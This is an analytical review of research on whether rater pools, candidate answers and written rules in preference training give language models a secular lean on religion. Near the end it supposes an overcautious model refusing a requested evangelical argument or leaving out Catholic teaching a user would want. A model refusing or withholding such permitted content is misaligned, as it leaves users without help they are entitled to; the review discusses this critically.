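Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, found that religious raters stood out in a different way. They reanalysed 107,620 online comments that Deepak Kumar and colleagues had collected in 2021, each scored for toxicity from 0 to 4. They grouped the raters by age, sexuality and how important religion was to them, then tested whether each group gave higher scores to comments that everyone else also considered more toxic.

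Their measure starts from a quantity they call precision. For each score s, this is the share of the comments given that score by the group which the remaining raters placed above some threshold of toxicity. If the group orders comments as the others do, precision should rise with every step up the scale. The measure adds up the rises and subtracts any falls:

> Y(s) = sum, for i from 0 to s − 1, of [precision(s) − highest precision at any score from 0 to i]

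On a scale from 0 to 4, the sum of Y over all the scores, divided by 6, cannot exceed 1. If the other raters consider 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of a group's 0s, 1s, 2s, 3s and 4s toxic, that group gets 0.67. A group whose shares are 10%, 20%, 40%, 40% and 50% gets 0.33, because the other raters consider its 3s toxic no more often than its 2s, and its 4s only slightly more often.

Groups for whom religion was important consistently got lower results than the other groups (p < 0.05). The confidence intervals extended no more than 0.01 either way, so even a difference of a few hundredths could be statistically significant, and the size of the gap matters more than the p-value.

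This measure compares each group with the other raters, so a group will get a low result if it sees offence where others don't, or fails to see it where others do. That does not mean its judgement is poor. Mishra and colleagues found the same pattern among LGBTQ+ raters, whose outlook typically differs from that of devout raters. In a second dataset, of AI-generated images, groups of Black raters matched the crowd least well, but they were not the lowest when compared with trained raters following written guidelines.

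### How both findings can hold

The two studies measured different things. For example, a non-religious group might rate a racial insult 4, a crude joke about Jesus 1, and swearing at a referee 1, while a religious group rates them 3, 3 and 0. Both groups average 2, so a test for higher or lower ratings overall would find no difference, even though the groups disagree about which comments are worst. The weak effect of religion on reactions to sexual content in Li and colleagues' data, if real, would be a disagreement of this kind.

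This cannot be the whole explanation, because Kumar and colleagues also found that religious raters, even mildly religious ones, were more likely to give high toxicity scores. Politics may not account for the rest either, since their data also covered political leaning and religion was still one of the three traits with the clearest effects. The difference may come partly from the material, because raters can be offended by an insulting comment itself but judge a request to an AI assistant mostly by its consequences. The number of raters probably matters too. A study with 100 raters would usually miss a modest correlation of 0.15 between religiosity and a person's average rating. On balance, religion probably does affect judgements of offensive content somewhat. Li and colleagues' result is better evidence that the effect on judgements of harm is small than that it is zero.

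Even a modest effect of religion on what people find offensive could change who becomes a rater. OpenAI's first test for InstructGPT applicants was whether they agreed with its researchers about which content was sensitive. If religious applicants flagged more content than the researchers, or different content, they would have failed more often, even though OpenAI never asked about their faith. Mishra and colleagues recommend choosing the most responsive raters within each group, which would avoid this problem, but a company can do that only if it knows each rater's group.

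A trait that explains little of the variation in ratings can still have a large effect on the model. Suppose religious affiliation explained 2.3% of the variation in a choice between two answers, as much as all the traits together explained in the harm ratings. The gap between the groups would be about 15 percentage points, for instance if unaffiliated raters picked the secular answer 57.5% of the time and affiliated raters 42.5%. Under the formula for a fully tuned model, with β = 0.1 and even starting odds, a model trained on a pool with PRISM's share of unaffiliated raters would favour the secular answer by 1.5 to 1, while one trained on a pool with the world's share would favour the religious answer by nearly 5 to 1. A lower β would make these odds more lopsided, and OpenAI used 0.02 for InstructGPT, but real training stops well short of the formula's limit.

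The 2.3% in that example comes from ratings of harm, and nobody knows whether the figure for moral advice would be larger or smaller. A Hindu and an atheist may agree about how dangerous it is to explain illegal gun sales but disagree about whether an answer on caring for a parent should mention dharma. However, participants in all of these studies used their own judgement, while a company's raters usually follow written guidelines, which leave less room for personal belief.

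PRISM comes closest to the test that is needed. In 441 of its conversations (about 5.5%), the participant opened with a question about religion or spirituality and scored up to four answers to it. Each score is linked to the participant's profile, so a researcher could compare Christians' scores with those of non-religious people, though there are too few Muslims or Hindus for a similar comparison. Participants also chose their own questions, so believers and non-believers may have scored answers to different ones. Seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked the same question, "Does God exist?", but it isn't a request for moral advice, and 14 people are too few to show much.

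## Experiments on what preference training does to religious views

Differences between raters matter only if training passes them on to the model. Researchers have looked for this effect by comparing base models with tuned ones, examining reward models, and tuning copies of a model on different people's ratings. Most of these studies measured opinions, such as whether abortion should be legal, because surveys provide human answers for comparison. But a model's answers on abortion could match those of most Catholics without ever including a Catholic argument, so these experiments test for a secular default only indirectly.

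### A reversal in OpenAI's early models

The best-known comparison is now history, since OpenAI has withdrawn the models in it. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew polls of Americans. For each question they recorded the probability that a model gave to each answer letter, and compared those probabilities with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Their similarity score is

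> similarity = average over questions of [1 − W/(N − 1)]

where N is the number of answer options. W, the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average number of steps along the scale that the group's answers would have to move to match the model's. Suppose the options run from "a great deal" through "a fair amount" and "not much" to "not at all", and half of a group picks each of the first two. If the model puts all its probability on "a fair amount", half the answers have to move one step, so W is 0.5 and the score is 1 − 0.5/3, or 0.83. If the model puts everything on "not at all", W is 2.5 and the score is 0.17.

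The table compares davinci, a base model, with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned with human feedback.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholic | 0.792 | 0.701 | −0.091 |
| Nothing in particular | 0.789 | 0.699 | −0.090 |
| Protestant | 0.787 | 0.694 | −0.093 |
| Hindu | 0.775 | 0.706 | −0.069 |
| Muslim | 0.774 | 0.696 | −0.078 |
| Jewish | 0.772 | 0.706 | −0.066 |
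| Mormon | 0.769 | 0.696 | −0.073 |
| Agnostic | 0.767 | 0.716 | −0.051 |
| Buddhist | 0.764 | 0.709 | −0.055 |
| Atheist | 0.759 | 0.713 | −0.046 |
| Orthodox Christian | 0.752 | 0.692 | −0.060 |

Davinci was closer to Protestants and Catholics than to atheists and agnostics, while the tuned model, text-davinci-003, was closer to atheists and agnostics. The reversal doesn't depend on the order of the answer options. When Santurkar and colleagues shuffled them, the tuned model's gap between atheists and Protestants widened from 0.019 to 0.030.

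The scores give only limited support to the claim that tuning made the model secular. Americans who describe their religion as "nothing in particular" outnumber atheists and agnostics combined, and the tuned model matched them slightly worse than it matched Catholics. How often people attend services also made little difference. Text-davinci-003 came closest to those who attend a few times a year (0.705), followed by those who never go (0.700) and those who go more than once a week (0.689).

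The tuned model scored 0.718 with Democrats and 0.679 with Republicans, a gap twice the size of the one between atheists and Protestants. The religious gap may therefore be partly a by-product of the political one. On questions about religion, Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003 agreed most with conservatives.

Similarity fell for every group, mostly because the tuned model typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. If a group's answers are spread evenly over four options, a model that also spreads its probability evenly scores a perfect 1, while a model that puts all its probability on the second option scores 0.67. This also makes the reversal harder to interpret, because a very confident model's score falls less for a group whose members agree with one another. If atheists are more united than Protestants on these questions, they could overtake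 Protestants even if the model's views became no more secular. For political groups, the researchers tried to separate the effect of confidence from a change in views by comparing the model with each group's most common answers, and found it close to those of liberals and moderates. They report no such check for religion.

Text-davinci-003 is also not a tuned version of davinci. OpenAI built it on text-davinci-002, which came from a different base model, code-davinci-002. A pair of models from AI21 Labs is closer to a real before-and-after comparison, although the company disclosed so little that its "base" model may already have had some tuning. In that pair, the score for Protestants fell from 0.811 to 0.797 and the score for atheists from 0.772 to 0.770, so Protestants still scored higher.

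The results for smaller religions are even less reliable. With the options in their usual order, text-davinci-002 matched Muslims and Hindus worst of all the religious groups, at 0.729 and 0.728, against 0.755 for Protestants. With the options shuffled, it matched both groups better than it matched Protestants (0.717 and 0.722 against 0.702). Because the ranking changes with the order of the options, it is poor evidence of what the model has learned about Islam or Hinduism.

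### Training on a chosen mix of opinions

Newer surveys that compare models before and after preference training are hard to run because base models tend to pick whichever option comes first. Recent experiments control the training data instead. Liu and colleagues took 104 Pew questions on which two groups of Americans, defined by religion, most often give different answers. They trained base models on paraphrases of some of these questions, using eleven mixtures in which the first group's share of the answers ranged from 0% to 100%. They did the same with groups defined by political party and education.

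The tuned models exaggerated the imbalance in their training data, and they also leaned the same way, though less strongly, on questions left out of training. On those questions, the lean stopped growing once one side supplied more than about 70% of the answers. A religious or secular lean can therefore spread beyond the topics that raters judged. When the models reasoned before answering, the exaggeration mostly disappeared, and they leaned towards the larger group roughly in proportion to its share of the data. Since many current models reason first, the effect in practice may be closer to proportional.

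Liu and colleagues also tried to remove a lean, but they studied political party rather than religion. A second round of training on example answers, balanced between the two parties, removed the lean regardless of where the model started. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on choices between answers without a separate reward model, was much less effective. Balanced data left the model close to where it had started, and an extreme lean went away only when the data clearly favoured the other side. If religion works the same way, a developer whose example answers had produced a secular default might change little by hiring a perfectly representative pool of raters.

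One-sided training may also weaken a model's ability to give the other side's answer on request. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tuned GPT-4.1 mini, a Llama model and a Gemma model towards one end of a cultural scale, such as individualism versus collectivism. At first all three could answer from either end when asked. Their ordinary answers soon came mostly from the trained end, and with more training they increasingly chose that end even when explicitly told to choose the opposite.

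In most of these failures, the model could no longer identify which answer expressed the view the user had asked for. Only a small share were outright refusals to follow the instruction. Extra training on identification alone restored much of the lost ability and left the default mostly in place. None of the six cultural scales concerns religion, though Dierking and colleagues also repeated the experiment on Pew questions that divide two demographic groups. By analogy, heavy tuning towards secular answers might make a model worse at recognizing a Hindu answer, as well as less likely to offer one. It might also be possible to fix the first problem without affecting the second.

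Both experiments used data that deliberately took sides. The ordinary preference data that Bhatia and colleagues tried had a much weaker effect. Even on abortion, it left their model's stances largely where the sample conversations had put them, with all three tuning methods they used. The companies' own data could be different.

### What reward models favour

On 493 Pew questions, the seven reward models that Elle studied best matched Southerners and people with less formal education, using much the same similarity score as Santurkar and colleagues. Reward models learn from raters' choices, so this result is not what one would expect if the raters had a secular lean.

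The study's appendix reports how similarly the seven reward models ranked the groups within each trait, with 1 meaning identical rankings. The figure is 0.67 for religion, compared with 0.91 for income and 0.44 for attendance at services. The rankings were therefore broadly similar on which religions' members the models matched best, but less similar on whether the models matched frequent worshippers better than people who never attend. Some religious groups ranked consistently low, as did people at the political extremes.

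Those low ranks are weak evidence that raters taught the reward models to disfavour religion, because davinci had a similar profile without preference tuning. It too was closer to Southerners than to people from other regions, and closer to people without a high-school diploma than to graduates. Its two worst matches among the religious categories were Orthodox Christians and atheists. Perhaps reward models inherit this profile from their base models. Another possible explanation is that the similarity score favours groups whose members disagree a lot, since reward models may spread their probabilities fairly evenly.

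A more direct test has a reward model choose between a religious answer and a secular one. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) builds such a test from the World Values Survey, which has interviewed people in more than 100 countries. Ten of the survey's questions place each person on two scales. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress quality of life and personal freedom. The traditional end includes the importance of God, but also obedience, national pride and respect for authority.

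The researchers took 24 prompts from PRISM and had GPT-4o write two answers to each that leaned opposite ways on a survey question without quoting it. Six models then chose between the answers. Two were purpose-built reward models, and four were general models, such as GPT-4.1 mini, used as judges.

When given no information about the user, the six models leaned secular overall. All of them preferred answers that gave God little importance, and they also favoured answers with little national pride or deference to authority. Their preferences differed on abortion and homosexuality. About 54% of the survey's respondents fall on the traditional side of the scale, so the models' choices don't reflect those of the typical respondent.

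This is better evidence of a secular lean than any of the similarity scores, because the models had to choose between answers that differed on the point at issue. The religious answers probably didn't lose because they were badly written, since human reviewers judged 98.6% of the samples they checked to be valid. But Ghate and colleagues did not test any base models, so their results can't show whether the lean came from raters or was already in the pretraining text. They also tested how models score ready-made answers, and a model that scores the secular answer higher might still write a religious one itself.

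### Telling a reward model about the user

Ghate and colleagues then gave the models a profile of a user and measured how often they picked the answer that user should prefer. They drew 18 sets of values from real survey respondents and combined each with 16 sets of stylistic tastes, such as preferring short or warm answers. A full profile contained about 200 statements about values and four about style.

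In the best case, accuracy rose from 42% with no profile, where guessing would give 50%, to about 75% with a full one. With only the relevant statements, it exceeded 99%. That last figure is high partly because the researchers kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 had judged correctly when it saw the relevant facts. Still, the gap shows that a model can use a statement such as "God is very important in my life" when it appears almost alone, but often misses it among 200 others.

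Despite their secular lean, the models were only 1 or 2 percentage points more accurate for secular users than for traditional ones when given a user's profile. Some mistakes favored religious answers. GPT-4.1 mini chose a faith-affirming answer for a user whose profile stated that God was not important in their life. It answered correctly only when the researchers had it reason step by step.

Style was a bigger obstacle. In some pairs, one answer fitted the user's values and the other fitted their taste in style, and the researchers didn't say which mattered more. The models chose style over values by a margin of about 33 percentage points. This suggests that a devout user who likes brief answers would often get a brief secular answer instead of a long religious one. The bias persisted when the profile contained equal numbers of statements about values and style, so the size of the values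 section doesn't explain it.

Earlier attempts at steering went worse. Elle tried one-line prompts that told a reward model to answer as, for example, a Hindu or someone who never attends services, and found almost no benefit. Most of the reward models matched a group slightly better without the prompt. Even when Santurkar and colleagues told text-davinci-003 which group to imitate, its answers to 500 contentious questions remained closer to those of atheists (0.756) than to those of Protestants (0.739). The newer models are more capable, which probably explains some of the improvement, but the instructions also differ. A prompt that only identifies someone as Hindu doesn't specify their view on gun control, which Hindus disagree about, whereas a profile in the user's own words may state the relevant belief.

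### Ratings from different groups of people

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trained models on ratings from different kinds of people, which the experiments above did not do. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, and each participant read five prompts touching on gender, along with a model's replies. Participants rated the replies for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness. The researchers then tuned seven models on ratings from one group or another, using the same number of ratings from each group.

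Models tuned on different groups' ratings differed slightly. Those tuned on women's ratings gave replies about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those tuned on men's. Models tuned on liberals' ratings scored about 5 points higher on emotional awareness than those tuned on conservatives', as did models tuned on White participants' ratings compared with those tuned on Black participants'. An LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored the replies.

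This is surprising because conservatives and Black participants had given the same replies higher ratings for emotional awareness, yet training on their ratings produced models that showed less of it. Perhaps stricter raters marked down weak replies that the others let pass, which gave the models more to learn from. Similarly, if religious raters were content with vague mentions of faith, training on their ratings might produce vaguer answers about religion than training on the ratings of a demanding minority. A difference between two groups' ratings does not by itself show how training on those ratings will change the models.

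Tuning on every individual rating reduced toxicity by about 50% more than tuning on majority verdicts did. This fits the earlier point that majority votes discard useful disagreement, although nobody has tested whether it holds for disagreement about religion.

Ali and colleagues did not analyse religion. They built separate models by gender, politics and ethnicity, and did not compare American and German ratings. Conservatives and Black Americans are on average more religious than liberals and White Americans, so religion could explain some of the differences between the models, but the data can't separate its effect from that of everything else that distinguishes these groups.

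Two researchers at Stanford ran a much smaller experiment comparing countries. They tuned four copies of a tiny Qwen model on PRISM ratings from the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico, using about 600 pairs of answers for each. They first removed conversations about politics and values, to test whether ratings of everyday chat would still teach a model a country's opinions. The American and British copies gave answers that differed slightly in length and punctuation. But on about 2,500 survey questions, some of them about religion, no copy matched its own country reliably better than the others did. All four were closer to American and British opinion than to Chilean or Mexican opinion, presumably because of Qwen's original training text.

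This experiment doesn't isolate religion either. Country is a rough proxy for religion, and the filtering removed the conversations in which a rater's religion was most likely to matter. The model was also so small, and the ratings so few, that the experiment might have missed a real effect.

### An experiment that would isolate religion

Liu and colleagues come closest to testing what preference training does to religious views, since they varied the religious make-up of the training data and held the rest fixed. But they trained on the majority answers of survey groups, whereas raters in preference training judge whole replies. A Baptist rater may well prefer a clear secular reply to a muddled Christian one.

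A proper test would start with several hundred raters from each of a few religions and as many with no religion, all from the same countries and similar in age, education and politics. All raters would judge the same pairs of replies to moral questions, under the same instructions. One reply in each pair would report religious reasons and the other would leave them out. Both would be similar in length and tone, so that raters weren't just rewarding brevity. The researchers would then tune a separate copy of the same starting model on each group's ratings, using the same number of ratings for each copy.

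Two models can differ by chance, so the design also needs an estimate of how large chance differences are. Researchers could split the non-religious raters at random, tune a model on each half's ratings, and repeat all the training runs a few times. If the Muslim and non-religious models differed no more than the models tuned on the two halves, the experiment would have found no evidence that the raters' religion affected the models.

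The starting model and the finished models would write open-ended answers to new moral questions, and readers who didn't know which model was which would count the religious reasons. Suppose the starting model mentions religion in 20% of its answers. If the model tuned on non-religious raters drops to 5% and the one tuned on religious raters rises to 30%, the raters' religion matters a great deal. If both drop to 5%, preference training is removing religion, but the raters' religion isn't the reason. If both stay near 20%, the ratings contribute little to any secular default, which comes from earlier training or from rules the developer adds separately.

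Matching the groups on politics would isolate the effect of religion, but a company that plans to hire more believers would also need the unmatched comparison. The study need not be enormous, since Ali and colleagues did much of this for gender, politics and ethnicity with about 1,100 people. However, it would be hard to recruit enough Hindus or Muslims through a website like Prolific. The researchers might also have to write many of the religious replies themselves, because a model that rarely mentions religion won't produce many for raters to choose.

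## Experiments on the answers raters are given to choose from

If a model almost never writes a spiritual reply, raters cannot show that some users would prefer one. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this problem of missing candidates with two replies to a user who says, "I'm struggling with a loss." One expresses hope that the support of her faith will bring her strength, and the other says that healing takes time.

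The example is hypothetical and involves comforting someone rather than moral reasoning, but the same thing could happen with the question about a father's care home. The researchers, most of them at Meta, measured how narrow the range of answers is for ordinary requests and tested whether widening it changes what a model learns.

### What people chose

The polling firm YouGov recruited 15,000 adults for the study, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The samples matched each country's population on age, gender, education and region, but not on religion. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and picked a favourite from four short replies to each.

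Meta's Llama 3.3 70B wrote all four replies to each prompt. One was its default reply. For the other three, the researchers asked Llama for replies that took different positions on a scale of values, then hand-picked one for each end of the scale and one balanced reply. Eighteen prompts used the scale from traditional to secular-rational values, and 24 used the one from survival to self-expression values. The remaining prompts concerned individualism or gender roles.

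One prompt was "Help me talk to my mom." The traditional reply recommends deference, obedience and gratitude, while the secular-rational reply treats the conversation as a problem to analyse. The balanced reply advises being honest while respecting the mother's point of view. A participant scored 0 for choosing a traditional reply, 0.5 for a balanced one and 1 for a secular-rational one, and the researchers averaged these scores across prompts. They scored the other scale the same way, with survival values at 0.

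People within each country differed widely. Most scores lay near the middle, but a substantial share fell in each of the four corners that the two scales form. The countries looked much alike, even though political scientists built these scales to capture differences between countries. Zhang and colleagues suggest that requests for a travel plan or a budget don't bring out the disagreements that questions about God or abortion do. If so, how religious a rater's country is may not help much in predicting which reply she prefers to an everyday request.

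These scores exclude every choice of the default reply. Americans chose it 61% of the time and Indians 35%, with the other three countries in between, whereas random picking would give 25%. The researchers left it out because it usually leaned secular-rational or towards self-expression, so including it would have given raters two replies at those ends of the scales and only one at the opposite ends. That is a fair reason, but leaving it out hides how often people were content with what the model would have written by default.

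Some raters may have chosen the default because it answered the question better. Only one of the traditional replies is overtly religious, and it explains how mitochondria became part of human cells. It credits a "divine hand" and attributes a modern biological theory to "ancient wisdom", so even a devout biologist would probably reject it.

### What the models wrote

The researchers then had 21 models write their own answers to the same prompts, 20 times each. The models came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others, and all are now at least a generation old. GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced reply that people had seen and judged which was more secular-rational, or closer to self-expression. Its judgments matched the researchers' hand labels 80% to 84% of the time on the traditional scale and 88% to 91% on the self-expression scale, depending on the language.

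In English, nearly all the models scored toward the secular-rational and self-expressive ends of the two scales. Zhang and colleagues call this an *algorithmic monoculture*, meaning that many models built by different companies produce the same outcome. They took the lowest score any model received on each scale and found that only 41% of people scored at least that high on both.

The other 59% may not all want traditional answers, because a participant could fall outside the models' range on the survival scale alone, for example by preferring budgeting advice that puts an emergency fund first.

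The 41% also rests on few choices per person. A participant saw about six prompts on the traditional scale and eight on the other. Removing the default replies leaves an average American with two or three choices on the first scale and three on the second. If everyone made two choices on one scale and three on the other, picking at random among the three remaining replies each time, 42% would score 0.5 or more on both. So if the lowest model scores were near the midpoint, a figure of about 41% could arise even if nobody had a stable preference.

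The scores for models and people are not quite comparable either. A person had to choose the openly secular reply to score 1, but a model scored 1 whenever the judge found its answer even slightly more secular than the balanced reply. A model with a mild but consistent lean would therefore look extreme. The result is good evidence that the models lean the same way, but much weaker evidence of how far they lean or how many people they fail to suit.

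The lean was somewhat weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values. When asked to introduce a paper on the importance of Wikipedia, a small Llama model wrote in English about inclusivity and civic engagement, but in Hindi it listed practical benefits such as free access and saved time.

The same training produced both answers, so whatever causes the lean doesn't act equally in every language. Hindi training text may express different values, or companies may tune their models mostly in English, with the effect carrying over only partly to other languages. The difference in the Wikipedia example could also come from writing style, if a small model writes plainer Hindi than English and the judge treats plainness as a concern with practical needs.

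### Four separate answers, or four at once

Developers usually get candidate answers by running the same prompt several times. The answers differ because a model picks each word at random, weighted by the probability it assigns to each option. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely words. Zhang and colleagues found that raising the temperature did not reliably widen the range of values in the answers. Given the message "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" four times, GPT-4o opened every reply with "Of course!" and nearly always asked what was on the user's mind.

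Across the models, a set of four such answers included at least one traditional answer for only 15% of prompts, and at least one survival answer for 30%. If a model writes a traditional answer with probability q on each run, the chance of getting at least one in n runs is

> 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is the same for every prompt, a result of 15% with n = 4 implies that q is about 4%. At that rate, a developer would need to sample about 23 replies to have a 60% chance of getting at least one traditional answer, and few raters would read that many replies to the same question.

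The researchers asked a model to write four responses in a single output that "represent diverse values", without saying which values. The model can take its earlier answers into account as it writes the next, so one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. They call this *negatively correlated sampling*. It raised the share of prompts with at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one survival answer from 30% to 53%.

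The models were therefore already able to write traditional answers but seldom did so unprompted. However, asking for diverse values does not necessarily produce religious ones. For the procrastination prompt, GPT-4o wrote four answers that differed mainly in how strongly they encouraged the user to get back to work. Four replies to a grieving user could differ just as much and all be secular. A developer who wants raters to see a religious answer may have to ask the model for one.

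### Training on each kind of choice

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the choice of answers affects what a model learns. They used about 5,500 opening prompts from PRISM for training and another 608 for testing. They prepared three sets of candidate answers to the same prompts: four answers that Llama wrote separately, the original PRISM answers from 21 models, and four diverse answers that Llama wrote at once.

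GPT-4o took the place of the raters. In one version of the experiment it always picked the most traditional candidate, and in others the most secular-rational, the most self-expressive or the most survival-oriented. The researchers then tried four ways of teaching these preferences to two Llama models:

- **Prompt steering** shows the model ten chosen answers as examples and leaves its parameters alone.
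- **Supervised fine-tuning** trains the model to imitate the chosen answers.
- **DPO**, run after fine-tuning, also uses the rejected answers.
- **GRPO**, a form of reinforcement learning also run after fine-tuning, has the model write new answers and rewards those the judge prefers.

The table shows how often the judge found the larger model's answers more traditional after training than before. A result of 50% means that training made the answers no more or less traditional overall.

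| Method | Four separate Llama answers | Answers from 21 models | Four diverse Llama answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt steering | 50.5% | 51.6% | 58.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50.2% | 54.1% | 70.8% |
| DPO | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| GRPO | 61.6% | 58.9% | 79.4% |

When one model generated the candidate answers separately, three of the four methods had almost no effect. If all four candidates are equally secular, the judge chooses arbitrarily and the model learns from noise. Using 21 models helped only slightly, because they tended to give the same kind of answer. Asking one model for diverse answers worked far better than using all 21.

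The same judge chose the training answers and scored the results. This would normally be a serious flaw, but it matters less here because the experiment tests whether a model can learn the judge's preferences at all, even mistaken ones. The model mostly could not learn them when the judge chose from ordinary candidate answers.

GRPO is a partial exception, because a model that writes new answers during training can move beyond the original candidates. But the researchers rewarded those answers with the judge, which was already set to favor traditional values. A company's reward model would be trained only on raters' choices, and if those were close to arbitrary, it would provide little useful signal. Even with the judge's help, the smaller Llama model reached only 51.2% on separate answers.

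### If every rater wanted tradition

The judge in this experiment acted like a pool of raters who always preferred the most traditional answer. Real raters would agree less, even if all of them were devout. Yet DPO on ordinary candidates did not make the model's answers more traditional. A company that hired only religious raters but drew candidates in the usual way could expect much the same result. Its situation would be close to the limiting case in which no candidate is religious. Religious answers are probably scarcer than traditional ones, because an answer can count as traditional by praising discipline or respect for parents without mentioning God.

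More varied candidate answers give raters more influence in either direction, so they would not necessarily make a model more religious. When the judge preferred secular-rational answers, DPO on diverse candidates raised the larger model's result from 51% to 64%, making the model more secular. A company that offered more varied answers but kept a mostly secular pool of raters might strengthen a secular default, if those raters do prefer secular answers.

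The experiment also can't show where the default came from, because developers had already tuned the models that wrote the candidate answers. It does explain how a default can survive new rounds of tuning even when raters would prefer something else.

Training on diverse answers had side effects too. Asked how to make a sustainable garden, one tuned model opened with "For the Traditionalist" and recommended heirloom vegetables. Another answered a question about organic food in the voice of a budget-conscious shopper. If models answered religious questions this way, a user might get a paragraph headed "For the Hindu" that includes Hindu reasoning but presents one view as if all Hindus held it.

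### A dataset with wider choices

Zhang and colleagues then collected human ratings of more varied answers. Their public dataset, Community Alignment, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. In the first exchange of each conversation, annotators chose among three diverse answers and Llama's default. In later exchanges, all four answers were diverse. The researchers told Llama to avoid openings such as "As a [type of person]", which should reduce the labelling problem.

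The instructions told annotators to rely only on their own opinions and ignore what the company might value. When annotators wrote their own prompts, the instructions invited them to raise something that mattered to them and listed religion among the suggestions.

The researchers built subsets balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, and also recorded education and politics. Unfortunately, they did not record religion, even though 1,192 of the annotators lived in India. If those annotators matched India's religious makeup, about 950 would be Hindu, compared with five in PRISM. The real number may differ because, like OpenAI's contractors, they were mostly graduates who knew English.

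Annotators explained 44% of their choices in writing, and a researcher could search those explanations for mentions of faith. The search would miss believers who didn't mention their faith, and it couldn't identify non-religious annotators for comparison. Asking annotators about their religion in a future round would make the comparison possible. That round would also need enough Hindu annotators to include them in the comparison, and answers different enough for the choices between them to be informative.

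## Written rules about religion, and refusals and warnings

Even devout raters with varied answers to choose from might pick the secular one if their instructions favored it, and companies also train models directly on written rules. Such rules can lead a model to leave religion out of its answers. Even when a user asks about religion outright, they can lead the model to refuse to answer, or to explain a teaching and then correct the user.

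### Instructions for InstructGPT's raters

OpenAI asked InstructGPT's raters to judge whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. In the excerpts from the raters' instructions that Ouyang and colleagues published, the closest thing to a rule about religion is a general rule against denigrating members of particular groups. That rule covers insults to Hindus, for example, but doesn't address whether an answer should mention dharma.

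The more ordinary advice probably mattered more. OpenAI told raters that a helpful answer doesn't ramble or assume context that the task lacks. On the care-home question, both points count against a paragraph about what religions teach on caring for parents. OpenAI also wanted answers to suit an international audience, for instance by not taking "football" to mean the American game, and this weakly favours including the paragraph. For close calls, OpenAI told raters to ask which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help. Most people, including many who try to keep the Ten Commandments, don't want a customer assistant to bring them up.

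Raters also recorded whether each answer expressed a moral judgement, on the same form that asked about sexual content, violence and harmful advice. OpenAI trained the reward model on the rankings, not on this form, so the form could have affected the model only by changing how raters ranked answers. A rater who had just noted a moral judgement alongside a list of faults might have ranked the answer lower.

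### OpenAI's Model Spec

In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI encouraged models to answer culturally sensitive questions without promoting an agenda and said that no idea is inherently off limits for discussion. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a review of that version, lists separate rules on keeping an objective point of view, presenting opinions from anywhere on the spectrum, fairness and hateful content. These rules can conflict. If a user asks for the strongest evangelical case against same-sex marriage, the rule on opinions favours a full answer, but an overcautious reading of the rule on hateful content favours a refusal.

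The objectivity rule has the most bearing on a secular default. In 2025 OpenAI told its models to describe significant views fairly and to give them attention in proportion to the evidence behind them. That works well for vaccines, but it is much less clear how to apply it to what a daughter owes her father, because a Catholic's reasons include revelation, which isn't evidence of the usual kind. A model could give Catholic reasons little space, or it could treat "what do Catholics hold, and why?" as the factual question, on which there is plenty of evidence. The second reading is more sensible, but the wording doesn't require it.

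How easily a user can change this behaviour depends on the rule's level of authority. Context alone can override OpenAI's weakest rules, which it calls guidelines. For example, asking for a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. User-level defaults are stronger, and only an explicit instruction overrides them. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the October 2026 revision keeps objectivity among these stronger defaults. A user can ask outright for an answer from one side, but the model shouldn't take a side just because it guesses the user would like that.

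Suppose a man writes that he is Catholic and asks whether to agree to a feeding tube for his mother, but doesn't ask for a Catholic perspective. The objectivity rule allows a model to tell him what the Church teaches about feeding tubes, because reporting a teaching is different from taking the Church's side. A cautious model might still give him only the medical facts and the law, as it would anyone. The same revision adds a subsection on context, covering how earlier conversations and stored memories should inform the model's view of what a person wants. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, summarises it as advice to adapt to what the model knows about the user without overgeneralising. On that reading, the man's faith is a good reason to include Catholic teaching, but the model shouldn't assume he accepts all of it.

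Another new passage, in which OpenAI asks the model to consider how users might respond after more thought, comes close to permitting a model to raise religion first. Mowshowitz quotes a sentence from it saying that a user might realise that "a choice that seems harder in the moment better serves their deeper commitments." For many people those commitments are religious, so a model could reasonably ask the woman with the care-home question whether she has any that bear on it. The passage could also lead a model to interfere with a religious choice. If a woman asks how to dress modestly by her community's standards, a model might "help her reflect" on whether she really wants to. OpenAI tries to prevent this by telling the model not to treat its prediction of what someone might eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

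The text settles neither case, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so fail to teach the model what to do in difficult cases. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains why OpenAI avoids ruling on moral questions in general. If the company trained models to decide which instructions to obey by its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That is a good reason for a model not to tell the Catholic man what to do, but it doesn't justify leaving out what his Church teaches, because omitting it is also a choice about which considerations he sees.

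OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people worldwide how models should behave, found that they largely agreed with the Model Spec, and changed it in response to some of the disagreements. In Coyne's terms, these people supplied evidence but had no authority, because OpenAI chose which changes to make. The results would be more useful here if OpenAI compared the answers of religious and non-religious respondents on when a model should bring up religion.

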